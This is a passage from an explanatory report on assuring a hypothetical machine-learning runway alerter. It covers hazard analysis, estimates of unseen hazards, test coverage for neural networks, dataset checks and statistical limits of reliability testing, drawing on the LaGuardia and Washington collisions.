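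Other comparisons also favour STPA. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and her colleagues applied it to an aircraft wheel brake that engineers had already analysed with the standard aerospace process, and found omitted hazards involving software, human factors and operations. This result is less persuasive than an independent one would be, because Leveson developed STPA. At Japan's space agency, STPA found everything in a spacecraft's fault tree, as well as further scenarios, according to slides by Kim. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* judges STPA a better choice than functional hazard assessment.

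Sulaman and colleagues found much less difference. One analyst applied STPA to a car's collision avoidance system and found 22 hazards, and another applied FMEA and found 21. Thirteen hazards were on both lists, which made 30 in all, so each list omitted at least eight. STPA gave more detailed causes, but the types of hazard were similar.

### Why no list can prove that it is complete

To certify that a list of hazards is complete, someone would need a complete list to compare it with. A reviewer can check that the analysts considered all four kinds of unsafe command for every command in the diagram, but has no similar way to check that they thought of every circumstance in which a command would be unsafe, because the circumstances come from the analysts' own knowledge. Leveson writes that STPA can find "unknown unknowns" early in development. The comparisons support this for some hazards,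 but they can't show that no hazards remain undiscovered.

Two incomplete lists can at least give an estimate of what both omit. Ecologists use the same idea, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ hazards and have m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

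With the figures from Sulaman and colleagues, the estimated total is 22 × 21 / 13, or about 35.5 hazards. The two analysts found 30 between them, so an estimated five or six would remain that neither found.

The estimate depends on how the analysts count hazards. In the detailed matching, 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards, because two STPA entries each cover two FMEA entries. If we merge each pair of FMEA entries, FMEA has 19 hazards, 11 of them in common with STPA. The estimated total then becomes 38, with eight hazards missing.

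The formula also assumes that the searches are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Obvious hazards appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Methods that look for different things have less overlap, which makes the estimate too high. A category that both analysts ignore doesn't affect the estimate. Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error, perhaps because the car system needs little human input, and the formula would give the same answer however many such hazards there were.

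### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 is a car industry standard for hazards that arise without a fault. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), it sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known in advance. The runway examples in this grid are invented, except for the convoy.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A truck with a transponder crosses in clear weather, and tests show that the system tracks it | Trucks without transponders stand close together, and the system merges them |
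| **Unknown** | An unusual vehicle that nobody considered appears, and the system tracks it correctly | Nobody can give a current example, but the convoy belonged here until someone noticed the problem |

Engineers reduce the unknown area through analysis, testing and automated searches of simulations. They make known scenarios safe by changing the design or by excluding those scenarios from the operational design domain. They repeat this until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, but that risk is difficult to estimate. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that the standard requires an estimate of how much rare cases contribute to it, although nobody can anticipate all of them. Some are as small as a change in one patch of an image. But rare cases aren't necessarily difficult, and a model may handle many that were not in its training data.

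Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the unknown area may be too large to search. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes road driving as having a "heavy tail" of situations that are each very unlikely but so numerous that together they pose a risk engineers can't ignore. Many of these situations are new combinations of ordinary things, as was the combination of fire trucks, missing transponders and a landing jet at LaGuardia.

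A simple model shows why the number of types matters. Suppose that surprises of type i occur λᵢ times a year on average, independently of one another, and that engineers permanently fix each type the first time it appears. After t years, the expected number of surprises per year is

Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢt).

Suppose one airport has 10 types of surprise that each occur once in 10 years, and another has 10,000 types that each occur once in 10,000 years. Both start with one surprise a year. If engineers remove each type after it first occurs, then after 30 years the first airport has one surprise every 20 years. The second still has one almost every year, because its engineers have removed only about 30 of its 10,000 types.

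In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) apply this reasoning to a developer who collects 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the data, and if there are many such events, one or another of them will happen far more often than once every 100 million miles. Koopman and Wagner conclude that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost too much, even if the system handles every known one.

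Their argument depends on how heavy the tail is, which they don't show. The tail may be lighter at an airport than on public roads, because an airport is more controlled, with fences, trained drivers and a limited set of vehicles. An approver shouldn't assume a heavy or a light tail, since the airport's own reports contain some evidence of how often new types of hazard still appear.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

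Suppose the example airport's owner has 400 reports of runway conflicts and sorts them into 60 types. Twelve of the types occur only once. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to use this number in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n is the number of reports and f₁ the number of types that occur exactly once, then

probability that the next report is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 400 = 3%.

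This works because exactly 12 of the 400 reports are of a type that appears nowhere among the other 399. If the reports arrived in random order, the last one had a 12 in 400 chance of being of a type not seen before, and the next one has nearly the same chance. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected total probability of the types still unseen after n reports is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the same sum for n − 1 reports.

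The 3% is uncertain because the number of types seen only once could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, which would give 2% or 4%. The estimate also doesn't measure how many types are missing, because one unseen type with a probability of 3% gives the same result as 300 unseen types with a probability of 0.01% each.

Nor is it a miss rate, since the alerter may handle a new type correctly. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a model's accuracy into a part for well-represented situations and a part for the rest. The same can be done for misses. If u is the share of conflicts that are of unseen types, the overall miss rate is

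m = (1 − u) × m_seen + u × m_unseen.

With u at 3%, the alerter can meet its target of 1 in 1,000 only if it misses no more than 1 in 30 conflicts of unseen types, even if it catches every other conflict. Nobody can directly test how often it misses unseen types. To meet the target without relying on how the alerter handles them, the owner would need u below 1 in 1,000. If 12 types still occurred only once, that would take more than 12,000 reports, and at 20 conflicts a year the airport would need over 600 years to collect them.

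Even the 400 reports represent 20 years of conflicts, but the formula requires every report to come from the same conditions. Over 20 years, an airport's radar, procedures and traffic may change, so old reports may not reflect current conditions. The owner could collect 400 reports faster by pooling data from 20 airports, but a type that is rare at one airport may be common at another.

The reports must also be independent, but a pilot, a controller and a driver may all report the same event. If every event produced two reports, no type would appear exactly once in the reports, and the formula would put the chance of a new type at zero. The owner should therefore count events instead of reports. Publicity is harder to correct for. After an accident draws attention to one type of event, people may report more events of that type.

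The estimate depends most on how the owner sorts the reports. If the types are only "vehicle", "aircraft" and "person", none will occur only once, and the estimate is zero. If each type specifies the exact place, light, weather and number of vehicles, nearly every report will be unique, and the estimate approaches 100%. Pal and colleagues showed this with 1,533 recordings from body-worn motion sensors. The recordings fell into 14 types when sorted by activity. Adding the sensor's tilt made 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. When the types were finer still, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. (The five-second recordings overlapped by half, so they were not independent either.) An airport should settle on its types before it counts the reports, and should separate situations that could affect the alerter differently. For a system that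 relies on radar, a convoy and a single truck should be different types.

Even with careful sorting, the estimate leaves out conflicts that nobody noticed or reported.

### The Washington collision

The hazard behind the January 2025 collision of an Army helicopter and a regional jet near Washington had already been discovered, unlike the hazards that Good's formula is meant to estimate. The NTSB, like the National Academies, criticized how safety data was used, and the safety issues it listed included a lack of proactive sharing and analysis of data to find and reduce the risk of midair collisions.

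STPA is designed to anticipate accidents like this collision. The NTSB found no evidence of structural, system or engine failure in either aircraft, and it found the jet's crew, the helicopter's crew and the controllers qualified. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although staff were available to separate the two positions. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequency, and he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes. He told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to another runway, but they did not hear that word because reception was poor. When he told them to pass behind the jet, a 0.8-second press of the helicopter's own microphone key blocked part of the instruction.

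A conflict alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision. Less than two seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and they said they could. The alert would have met the invented airport's 15-second target, but it did not prevent the collision.

A low Good-Turing estimate would not have been reassuring here. The estimate counts only types of event that occur once, so a type recorded many times does not raise it. An airport can therefore have few undiscovered hazards and still be dangerous because nobody has acted on a known one. Its owner needs a record of what people did about each known type as well as an estimate of the unknown ones.

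### What Foundry can find

According to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*, the FAA searches for such hazards with Palantir's Foundry, which combines data from separate databases and flags places or practices with more trouble than normal for people to review. The first year of development should cost about $4 million. Foundry's sources include surface radar, NTSB filings, weather data and live aircraft tracking, FOD News (2026) reported, citing a Politico investigation.

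The FAA describes its wider plans in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), which does not mention Palantir. More than 200 operators share data with the FAA's analysis programme. The agency wants to use machine learning to search voluntary reports and maintenance logs for early signs of risk, and to warn analysts when a safeguard is close to failing. It also wants to study flights on which nothing went wrong. This could reduce dependence on what people choose to report, because flight recordings include events that nobody noticed.

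The best public evidence for Foundry comes from San Francisco. According to FOD News, the FAA banned parallel landings there in April 2026 after the software flagged a cluster of airborne collision alerts, which the agency linked to incorrectly applied landing procedures. This shows that the software can find a pattern the agency will act on, but not how many similar patterns it missed, how many of its other warnings led to no useful finding, or whether an analyst with the same data would have found the cluster anyway.

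Software that looks for clusters also needs events to repeat. It can't easily distinguish a type of event that has occurred only once from noise, and it can't find a type that has never occurred. An absence of hot spots is therefore weak evidence that an airport is safe. Jalopnik says Foundry could not have foreseen the LaGuardia collision. That seems right about the collision, but less certain about the weakness behind it. If surface radar records show tracks splitting and merging whenever vehicles gather near a runway, a search for unstable tracks could reveal the problem before an accident.

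NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy found a live demonstration "pretty impressive", while her predecessor Robert Sumwalt warned against relying on AI too much, according to Newswav's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls*. A more informative test would give the software only data from before January 2025 and check whether it ranks the helicopter traffic near Washington among the country's worst risks. The testers would also have to count how many other places it ranked as highly, and repeat the test for other accidents, including some the developers had not studied while building the tool.

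## Covering the operating conditions with data and tests

Once analysts have listed the hazards, testers have to find out how the system handles them. *Test coverage* is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised, so its value depends on what the set contains. Makers of conventional avionics measure how much of the code their tests have run. A trained model can pass that check with almost no testing, so testers of a runway alerter need to cover the conditions in which it will operate.

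### Coverage of code

Under DO-178C, the current edition of the standard for aircraft software, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which code runs during them. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose.

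The assurance level determines how thorough the tests must be. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires showing that changing each condition in a decision on its own can change the decision's outcome.

Suppose a conventional alerter must warn when a vehicle is on the runway AND an aircraft is either landing OR taking off. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

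| Test | Vehicle on runway | Aircraft landing | Aircraft taking off | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the vehicle, tests 1 and 3 only in the landing, and tests 3 and 4 only in the takeoff. The outcome changes within each pair. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with 20 conditions has over a million combinations, but 21 tests may be enough.

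MC/DC can still miss errors. If the programmer forgets the brackets, the software will warn when a vehicle is on the runway and an aircraft is landing, or whenever an aircraft is taking off, even if no vehicle is there. All four tests still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC for the faulty code. A test with only the takeoff condition true would expose the fault, and a careful tester working from the requirement would probably have included one.

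### Why the same measure fails for a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron j takes the outputs xᵢ of the previous layer and computes

aⱼ = max(0, Σ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ),

where the weights w and the offset b are parameters set by training. A program can do this for the whole network with a few loops, and it runs the same lines for every input. The only decision is whether the sum is above zero. In a large network, a single camera image will usually make the sum positive for some neurons and negative for others, so that one image can achieve full MC/DC.

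Code coverage cannot distinguish a good alerter from a useless one, because a network with random parameters runs the same code as a trained one and gets the same coverage. It can still find errors in the loops themselves, such as a layer that the program skips.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed a substitute called *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In three networks that read handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. Because this share varied with the network and the tests, the paper argued that it measures thoroughness far better than the number of lines of code run.

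Other experiments reached high neuron coverage easily. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites work in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all neurons, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only in tests added after coverage reached 100%. Both sets of figures can be right, because a lower activation threshold or a different network can give higher coverage.

Tests with higher neuron coverage do not necessarily find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that as they raised neuron coverage, their tests detected fewer defects, looked less natural and biased the networks towards particular answers. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, found that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based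 ones, both at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust. Gradient-based methods calculate which small changes to an input would most increase the network's error.

Researchers have since proposed many variants. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, built a tool that measures six of them, including a version of MC/DC, and applied it to TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground. One alternative, surprise coverage, is based on how far a network's internal values for a test are from those for its training data. In one experiment described in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), surprise coverage rose with the number of errors found, while measures based on neuron outputs did not. Other correlations in the survey changed with the dataset or the number of tests. Kim,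 Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, criticise the experiments behind a newer measure based on whole layers of neurons.

An approver shouldn't accept high neuron coverage as evidence of a low miss rate, because a test with a single truck might activate every neuron that a convoy would, and the network could still give the wrong answer for the convoy.

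### Writing the conditions down

Testers can cover the operating conditions only if someone has specified them. "All normal weather" is too vague for anyone to check whether the tests include it. The operational design domain needs named parameters, each with a range or a list of values.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the German Aerospace Center, describes a way to define a system's operating conditions. Following EASA, it uses "operational domain" for the conditions that apply to the whole system and "operational design domain" for those that apply to the part containing the trained model. The model's domain needs finer detail because developers use it to select data. A system-level entry such as "operates in rain" might become limits on the contrast of a camera image or the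 number of false radar echoes. Each parameter also needs a distribution showing how often each value occurs. Werner and colleagues tried the method on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its stored data, and report that this produced a more detailed domain than others had written for the same task.

The invented runway alerter might have these ten conditions, with four values each.

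| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, low sun, twilight, night |
| Visibility | Over 5 km, 1.5–5 km, 500 m–1.5 km, under 500 m |
| Precipitation | None, rain, snow, hail |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet, snow, ice |
| Aircraft using the runway | Landing, taking off, lined up, crossing |
| Other party | Aircraft, truck, car, person |
| Movement of the other party | Standing, starting to move, steady, braking |
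| Other vehicles within 50 m | None, 1, 2–4, 5 or more |
| Working transponders among the vehicles | All, most, a few, none |
| Available sensors | All, no camera, no multilateration, radar only |

The choice of where to divide the ranges can hide a problem. If the alerter works with 2 vehicles nearby but not with 4, a tester who tries only 2 will record the whole "2–4" range as covered. The divisions should therefore be based on what affects the sensors, and testers should include values at the edges of each range.

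### Testing combinations of conditions

Ten conditions with four values each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one test a minute, running them all would take about two years. Some combinations are impossible. For example, there can't be "a few" working transponders unless there are several vehicles. But removing the impossible combinations still leaves too many to test.

*Combinatorial testing* covers every combination of values for each small group of conditions, rather than for all ten together. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. They also form 120 groups of three, each with 64 combinations, for a total of 7,680. Each test sets all ten conditions, so it covers one combination for every pair and every group of three. Covering all the two-way combinations therefore takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests,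 and covering all the three-way combinations takes at least 7,680 / 120 = 64.

The actual numbers are higher because tests overlap. If testers choose values at random, the expected number of triples still uncovered after N tests is 7,680 × (63/64)ᴺ, which falls below one at 569 tests. For pairs, the expected number falls below one at 102 tests. Programs that choose each test to cover as many new combinations as possible need far fewer. Testers justify stopping at pairs or triples on the grounds that most past software failures needed only a few conditions to coincide, but those failures were mainly in conventional software.

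How many conditions had to coincide at LaGuardia depends on whether we count those for the missed alert or those for the collision. Four rows of the table seem relevant to the missed alert:

- A jet was landing.
- The truck was only just starting to move.
- Six other vehicles were close by.
- None of the vehicles had a transponder.

The collision also required conflicting clearances for the jet and the truck, a truck that drove past red lights, and a stop call that the truck's crew did not recognise in time. The alerter's tests don't have to reproduce these events, which made an alert necessary but don't explain why the alerter gave none.

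A test set that covers all triples will include a test with any three of the four conditions together, but it may not include one with all four. There are 53,760 four-way combinations, and one test covers 210 of them, so 120 tests cover at most 47%. But the FAA technical centre's explanation for the lost track involves only two of the conditions, the close group and the missing transponders, so even a set that covers only pairs would include a test with both.

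This success depended on the table having a row for nearby vehicles. An analyst who hadn't considered that radar echoes can merge might have left that row out, and the testers could then have covered every pair and triple in the table without trying a convoy. Combinatorial coverage measures how many of the table's combinations have been tested, so it can't reveal conditions that the hazard analysis missed.

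One test per combination also reveals little about a fault that appears only some of the time. If the alerter misses 1 convoy in 10, it will pass a single convoy test nine times out of ten. Testers can use statistics to work out how many repetitions they need.

### Complete and representative data

Developers can use the same table to check the recordings they train and test a model on. A dataset is *complete* if it contains enough examples from every relevant part of the operational design domain. It is *representative* if conditions occur in it about as often as they do in real use. These real-use frequencies are called the operational profile.

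These two properties are at odds when some conditions are rare. Suppose 1 conflict in 100 occurs in fog and, independently, 1 in 100 involves a convoy. A representative set of 10,000 conflicts would contain about one convoy in fog. The example airport, with 20 conflicts a year, would need 500 years to record that many. Developers therefore have to stage or simulate rare cases and add them to the dataset, which makes it unrepresentative.

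They can correct for this when they calculate the miss rate. If condition i accounts for a share pᵢ of real conflicts, and the system misses a share mᵢ of them, then

m = Σ pᵢmᵢ.

The system in the earlier example missed 1 demand in 20 in fog and none in clear weather. If half of the test set were recorded in fog, it would miss 1 recording in 40. The formula corrects this to 1 in 2,000 for an airport where 1 demand in 100 occurs in fog. The correction depends on a good estimate of how often each condition occurs, and it cannot give a miss rate for a condition with no recordings.

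Developers need to check combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately, because a dataset could have the right share of night recordings and of rain yet contain no rainy nights. They can count pairs and triples of conditions in the data, just as they do in tests. Camera images also differ in ways that no table of conditions lists, such as reflections or dirt on the lens. To find gaps of this kind, developers can compare images by the values that a neural network computes from them and look for regions with few examples, but this method will miss gaps that involve differences the network cannot recognise.

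EASA has supported research on these checks through the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, which examined dataset quality, how well models perform on new data and how robust they are. EASA planned to use the results to complete its list of acceptable methods. In November 2025, however, Werner and colleagues wrote that there were still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives for the operational design domain and related parts of the design. A developer who claims that a dataset is complete should therefore show how it was checked, and an approver has to judge whether that method could have found a gap.

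### Why generalisation bounds are too loose

A model *generalises* if it performs about as well on new examples as on those used to train it. Statistical theory offers limits, called generalisation bounds, on how much worse it can be. In a simple version, training selects one model out of H possible ones, using n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

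The bound becomes looser as H grows, because a search through more models is more likely to find one that fits the training examples by luck.

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 3.3. The theory then guarantees only that the error rate is below 330%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. To bring the term down to 1 in 1,000, developers would need about 11 trillion examples, which would take 28 million years to collect by recording every movement at the example airport.

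Researchers have derived tighter bounds, for example by compressing some trained networks into far fewer bits. But even a bound of 1% would be ten times too loose for the alerter's target. All such bounds also assume that new examples come from the same conditions as the training data. They limit the average error over those conditions, so a model could satisfy a tight bound and still miss every convoy.

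Developers get more useful evidence by testing the finished model on examples that were not used in its training. The number of possible models then doesn't matter, because they are testing only one.

### Altered recordings

*Robustness tests* show whether small changes to an input change the result. Testers take a recording in which the alerter correctly gives an alert, then blur the image, move a radar position by a few metres, remove one echo in ten or delay a track by a second. The conflict is still there, so the alerter should still give an alert. Testers can produce thousands of such cases from one recording without relabelling them.

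Testers must check that each change to a recording is realistic and leaves the correct answer the same. A one-second delay may leave too little time to act, and enough blur would make any camera's images unusable. The tests also stay close to the original recordings, so adding noise to pictures of a single truck will not produce pictures of a convoy.

### Wrong labels and leaked examples

A few wrong labels matter when the target is 1 miss in 1,000. Suppose 1 in 100 recordings labelled as conflicts shows two vehicles that were never going to meet. A perfect alerter would give no alert for those recordings, so it would appear to miss 1 conflict in 100. Engineers would probably notice this error, because they would examine each apparent miss.

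The opposite error, labelling a real conflict as routine traffic, is more dangerous because a system that gives no alert then appears to be correct, and nobody has a reason to look at the recording again. This error is especially likely if developers take their labels from an older system's alerts. ASDE-X gave no alert at LaGuardia, so labels taken from its log would have marked the collision as routine. Human labellers have similar trouble when fog hides the truck from them as well as from the model. Developers can reduce these errors by having two people label each recording independently, and by taking conflicts from incident reports as well as alert logs.

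*Leakage* occurs when information from the test examples gets into the training data. A camera takes many almost identical pictures of the same landing. If developers split the pictures at random, some will be in the training data and others in the test data, and a model can score well by memorizing that landing. Developers should keep all data from one event in the same set. To find out how the model would perform at another airport, they must test it on airports that were left out of the training data entirely.

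Developers can also gradually fit a model to a test set by running the same test after every change and keeping whichever version scores best. Someone outside the team should therefore hold a final test set that the developers never see.

### Plentiful traffic and scarce incidents

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have assembled public data that illustrates most of these problems. *Amelia* (2024) introduces about 9.19 terabytes of data from an FAA data service, covering over two years of surface movements at 42 US airports, including LaGuardia. The researchers also released a cleaned sample of 15 days per airport and a benchmark that uses 292 days from ten airports. They split the data into training and test sets by day, which keeps a single landing from appearing in both.

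The collection's size is weak evidence that it is complete. The sample contains about 709,000 tracks of aircraft, 90,000 of vehicles and 7.63 million of unknown type, so about nine tracks in ten have no known type. A developer could not easily use it to count convoys of trucks. The researchers did not pick out the dangerous events, and they list mining the data for safety-critical incidents as future work. The recordings also contain the sensors' errors, so if a surveillance system merged several trucks into one track, the dataset has only the merged track.

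The benchmark tests how well a model predicts where aircraft and vehicles will go. The researchers trained their model on different numbers of airports and measured the distance between its predicted and true positions after 50 seconds, using the best of several predicted paths.

| Training data | Average error over ten airports | Error at Newark | Error at New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each airport | 54 m | 58 m | 26 m |
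| One model, trained on Chicago Midway only | 108 m | 141 m | 80 m |
| One model, trained on seven airports including Newark | 58 m | 66 m | 55 m |
| One model, trained on all ten | 57 m | 70 m | 33 m |

Training on seven airports brought the average error close to that of the separate models. But at New Orleans, which was not among the seven, the error was more than twice that of a model trained there. This gap is hard to see in the average because the average includes the seven training airports. These are errors in predicted position, not missed alerts, but an error of 54 metres is about the width of a large runway and could place a truck on the wrong side of the runway edge. An airport that buys an alerter trained elsewhere should therefore ask for results from airports left out of training, and then test the alerter on its own traffic.

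*DESCENT* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports results for two ways of choosing the object whose path the model must predict. One is random, and the other uses a score that favours objects near possible conflict points and gives less weight to stationary ones. The score selects more relevant traffic than a random choice would. But Truck 1 was stationary at the runway's edge until seconds before the collision, so developers of an alerter should check that such a score doesn't exclude vehicles like it.

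In *World2Rules*, Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026) combined routine traffic from this collection with 300 reports of runway incidents to learn written rules that describe dangerous situations. A language model turned each report into simple facts, such as which aircraft was landing on which runway, and a model that interprets images did the same for routine scenes. The facts could use only 13 terms, which experts had chosen.

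A separate program then searched for rules that matched the incidents and none of the routine scenes. It discarded pairs of reports and scenes for which it could find no such rule, and added the remaining pairs one at a time. If a new pair made it impossible to fit all the accepted examples, the program removed some or all of that pair's examples. Finally, it deleted rules that matched few incidents. Fifteen rules remained, one of which identifies a conflict when one aircraft crosses a runway while another is landing on it.

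Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 real and 10 constructed, which contained 44 conflicts and 44 safe situations. The rules identified 39 of the conflicts (88.6%) and gave no false alerts. With 10 incident reports instead of 300, they identified only 16 (36.4%). Having fewer incident reports therefore raised the number of missed conflicts from 5 to 28, even though routine traffic was plentiful.

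The method scored 94.0% on F1, which combines the share of conflicts found with the share of alerts that are correct. Rules written directly by a language model scored 70.4%, and a single search without the repeated checks scored 50.8%. But missing 5 of 44 conflicts is more than 100 times the tolerable rate for a runway alerter. The 44 safe situations are also too few to show how often the rules would give false alerts over 400,000 movements a year.

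The test may also have been easier than real use, because people prepared its facts by hand. The rule about crossings would have covered the LaGuardia collision if the system had been given the fact that a truck was crossing. But neither radar return in the ASDE-X replay crossed onto the runway, so a system using the same radar would not have had that fact. The vocabulary has no terms for fog, transponders or groups of vehicles, and the rules do not consider how a situation develops over time.

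Deleting rules with little support is a sensible way to remove the language model's errors, but it can also remove a correct rule for a rare hazard. The program deletes any rule that explains fewer than a fifth as many incidents as the best one. If the best rule explains 50 incidents, the program would delete a correct rule that explains only nine convoy incidents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that after this step the rules may no longer cover every incident used to learn them.

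More routine recordings would not solve this problem. An airport could test how its alerter handles convoys by sending a group of trucks without transponders to the edge of a closed runway. Satellite receivers on board would record the trucks' true positions, which the airport could compare with the tracks the alerter formed.

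## Working out what a run of passed tests proves

Suppose the airport stages 30 conflicts with a convoy on a closed runway, and the alerter warns in time in all of them. An alerter that misses 1 convoy in 20 would pass all 30 tests about one time in five, so this result doesn't rule out a miss rate that high. Testers therefore work out how bad the system could be and still have a reasonable chance of passing every test.

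### The rule of three

If a system misses a share m of demands, and the outcome of one demand doesn't affect the next, the probability of n demands without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small. Thirty convoy tests without a miss show only that the alerter misses no more than about 1 convoy in 10. For the target of 1 in 1,000, the exact formula gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so testers need 2,995 demands without a miss.

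The testers can allow one miss if they decide to do so beforehand. They then add the probability of exactly one miss, nm(1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left side of the equation and solve it again, which gives about 4,740 demands. The table also shows how long the example airport, with 20 conflicts a year, would take to collect the demands, alone or together with 34 similar airports.

| Misses allowed | Demands needed | Years at one airport | Years at 35 airports | Chance that a system missing 1 in 2,000 passes |
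|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 150 | 4.3 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 237 | 6.8 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 315 | 9.0 | 39% |
| 12 | 19,440 | 972 | 28 | 82% |

A system with half the permitted failure rate still fails the shortest test more than three times in four. A supplier who wants a fair chance of passing needs either a much better system or a much longer test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems with cases drawn at random from a model of their operating conditions, also bases test length on a true failure rate of about half the limit. Its simplest formula is n ≥ (z/d)²p, where n is the number of test cases, p is the expected failure rate, d is the acceptable error in the estimate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p and d both at 1 in 2,000, the test needs about 7,700 cases, and the system still has only about a 50% chance of passing.

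The testers must choose the number of allowed misses before they start. If they plan for 2,995 demands without a miss and extend the test to 4,740 only when a miss occurs, a system whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and it passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

### How long the evidence takes to collect

Pooling 35 airports reduces the wait from 150 years to 4.3 years, but the resulting miss rate is an average over all of them. Each airport contributes only about 86 conflicts, which on their own show only that its miss rate is at most 1 in 29. One airport with an awkward layout could have a miss rate well above the target while the average is below it. The owners need other evidence that the airports are alike, such as similar sensors, layouts and traffic.

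A bigger difficulty is that the alerter prevents a collision only in the one conflict in 20 that people fail to resolve. The 35 airports together have 35 such conflicts a year, so they would need about 86 years to collect the required 2,995. After 4.3 years, the pooled record would contain only about 150. If the alerter caught all of them, that would show that it misses no more than 1 in 50, which would still allow a collision at each airport every 50 years. The airports can't assume that the alerter does as well on these conflicts as on the others, because the conditions that cause people to fail may also cause it to fail.

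Even identifying the 35 is hard once the alerter is in service. If a controller stops a truck just after an alert, nobody knows whether the controller would have stopped it anyway. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem for a machine-learning monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on how they model everyone's behavior. At a tower, analysts could settle some cases by checking whether the controller had begun to speak before the alert sounded.

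### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft is far harder to test. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one unit running nonstop. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need about 1,000 years.

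Two papers from 1993 made this argument for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Seeing a single failure would take over a million years with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units. They also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would shorten the wait. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

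The reason is that frequent bugs show up first. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. It cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Koopman's heavy tail of road hazards is slow to remove for the same reason.

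Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer with no earlier opinion of a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

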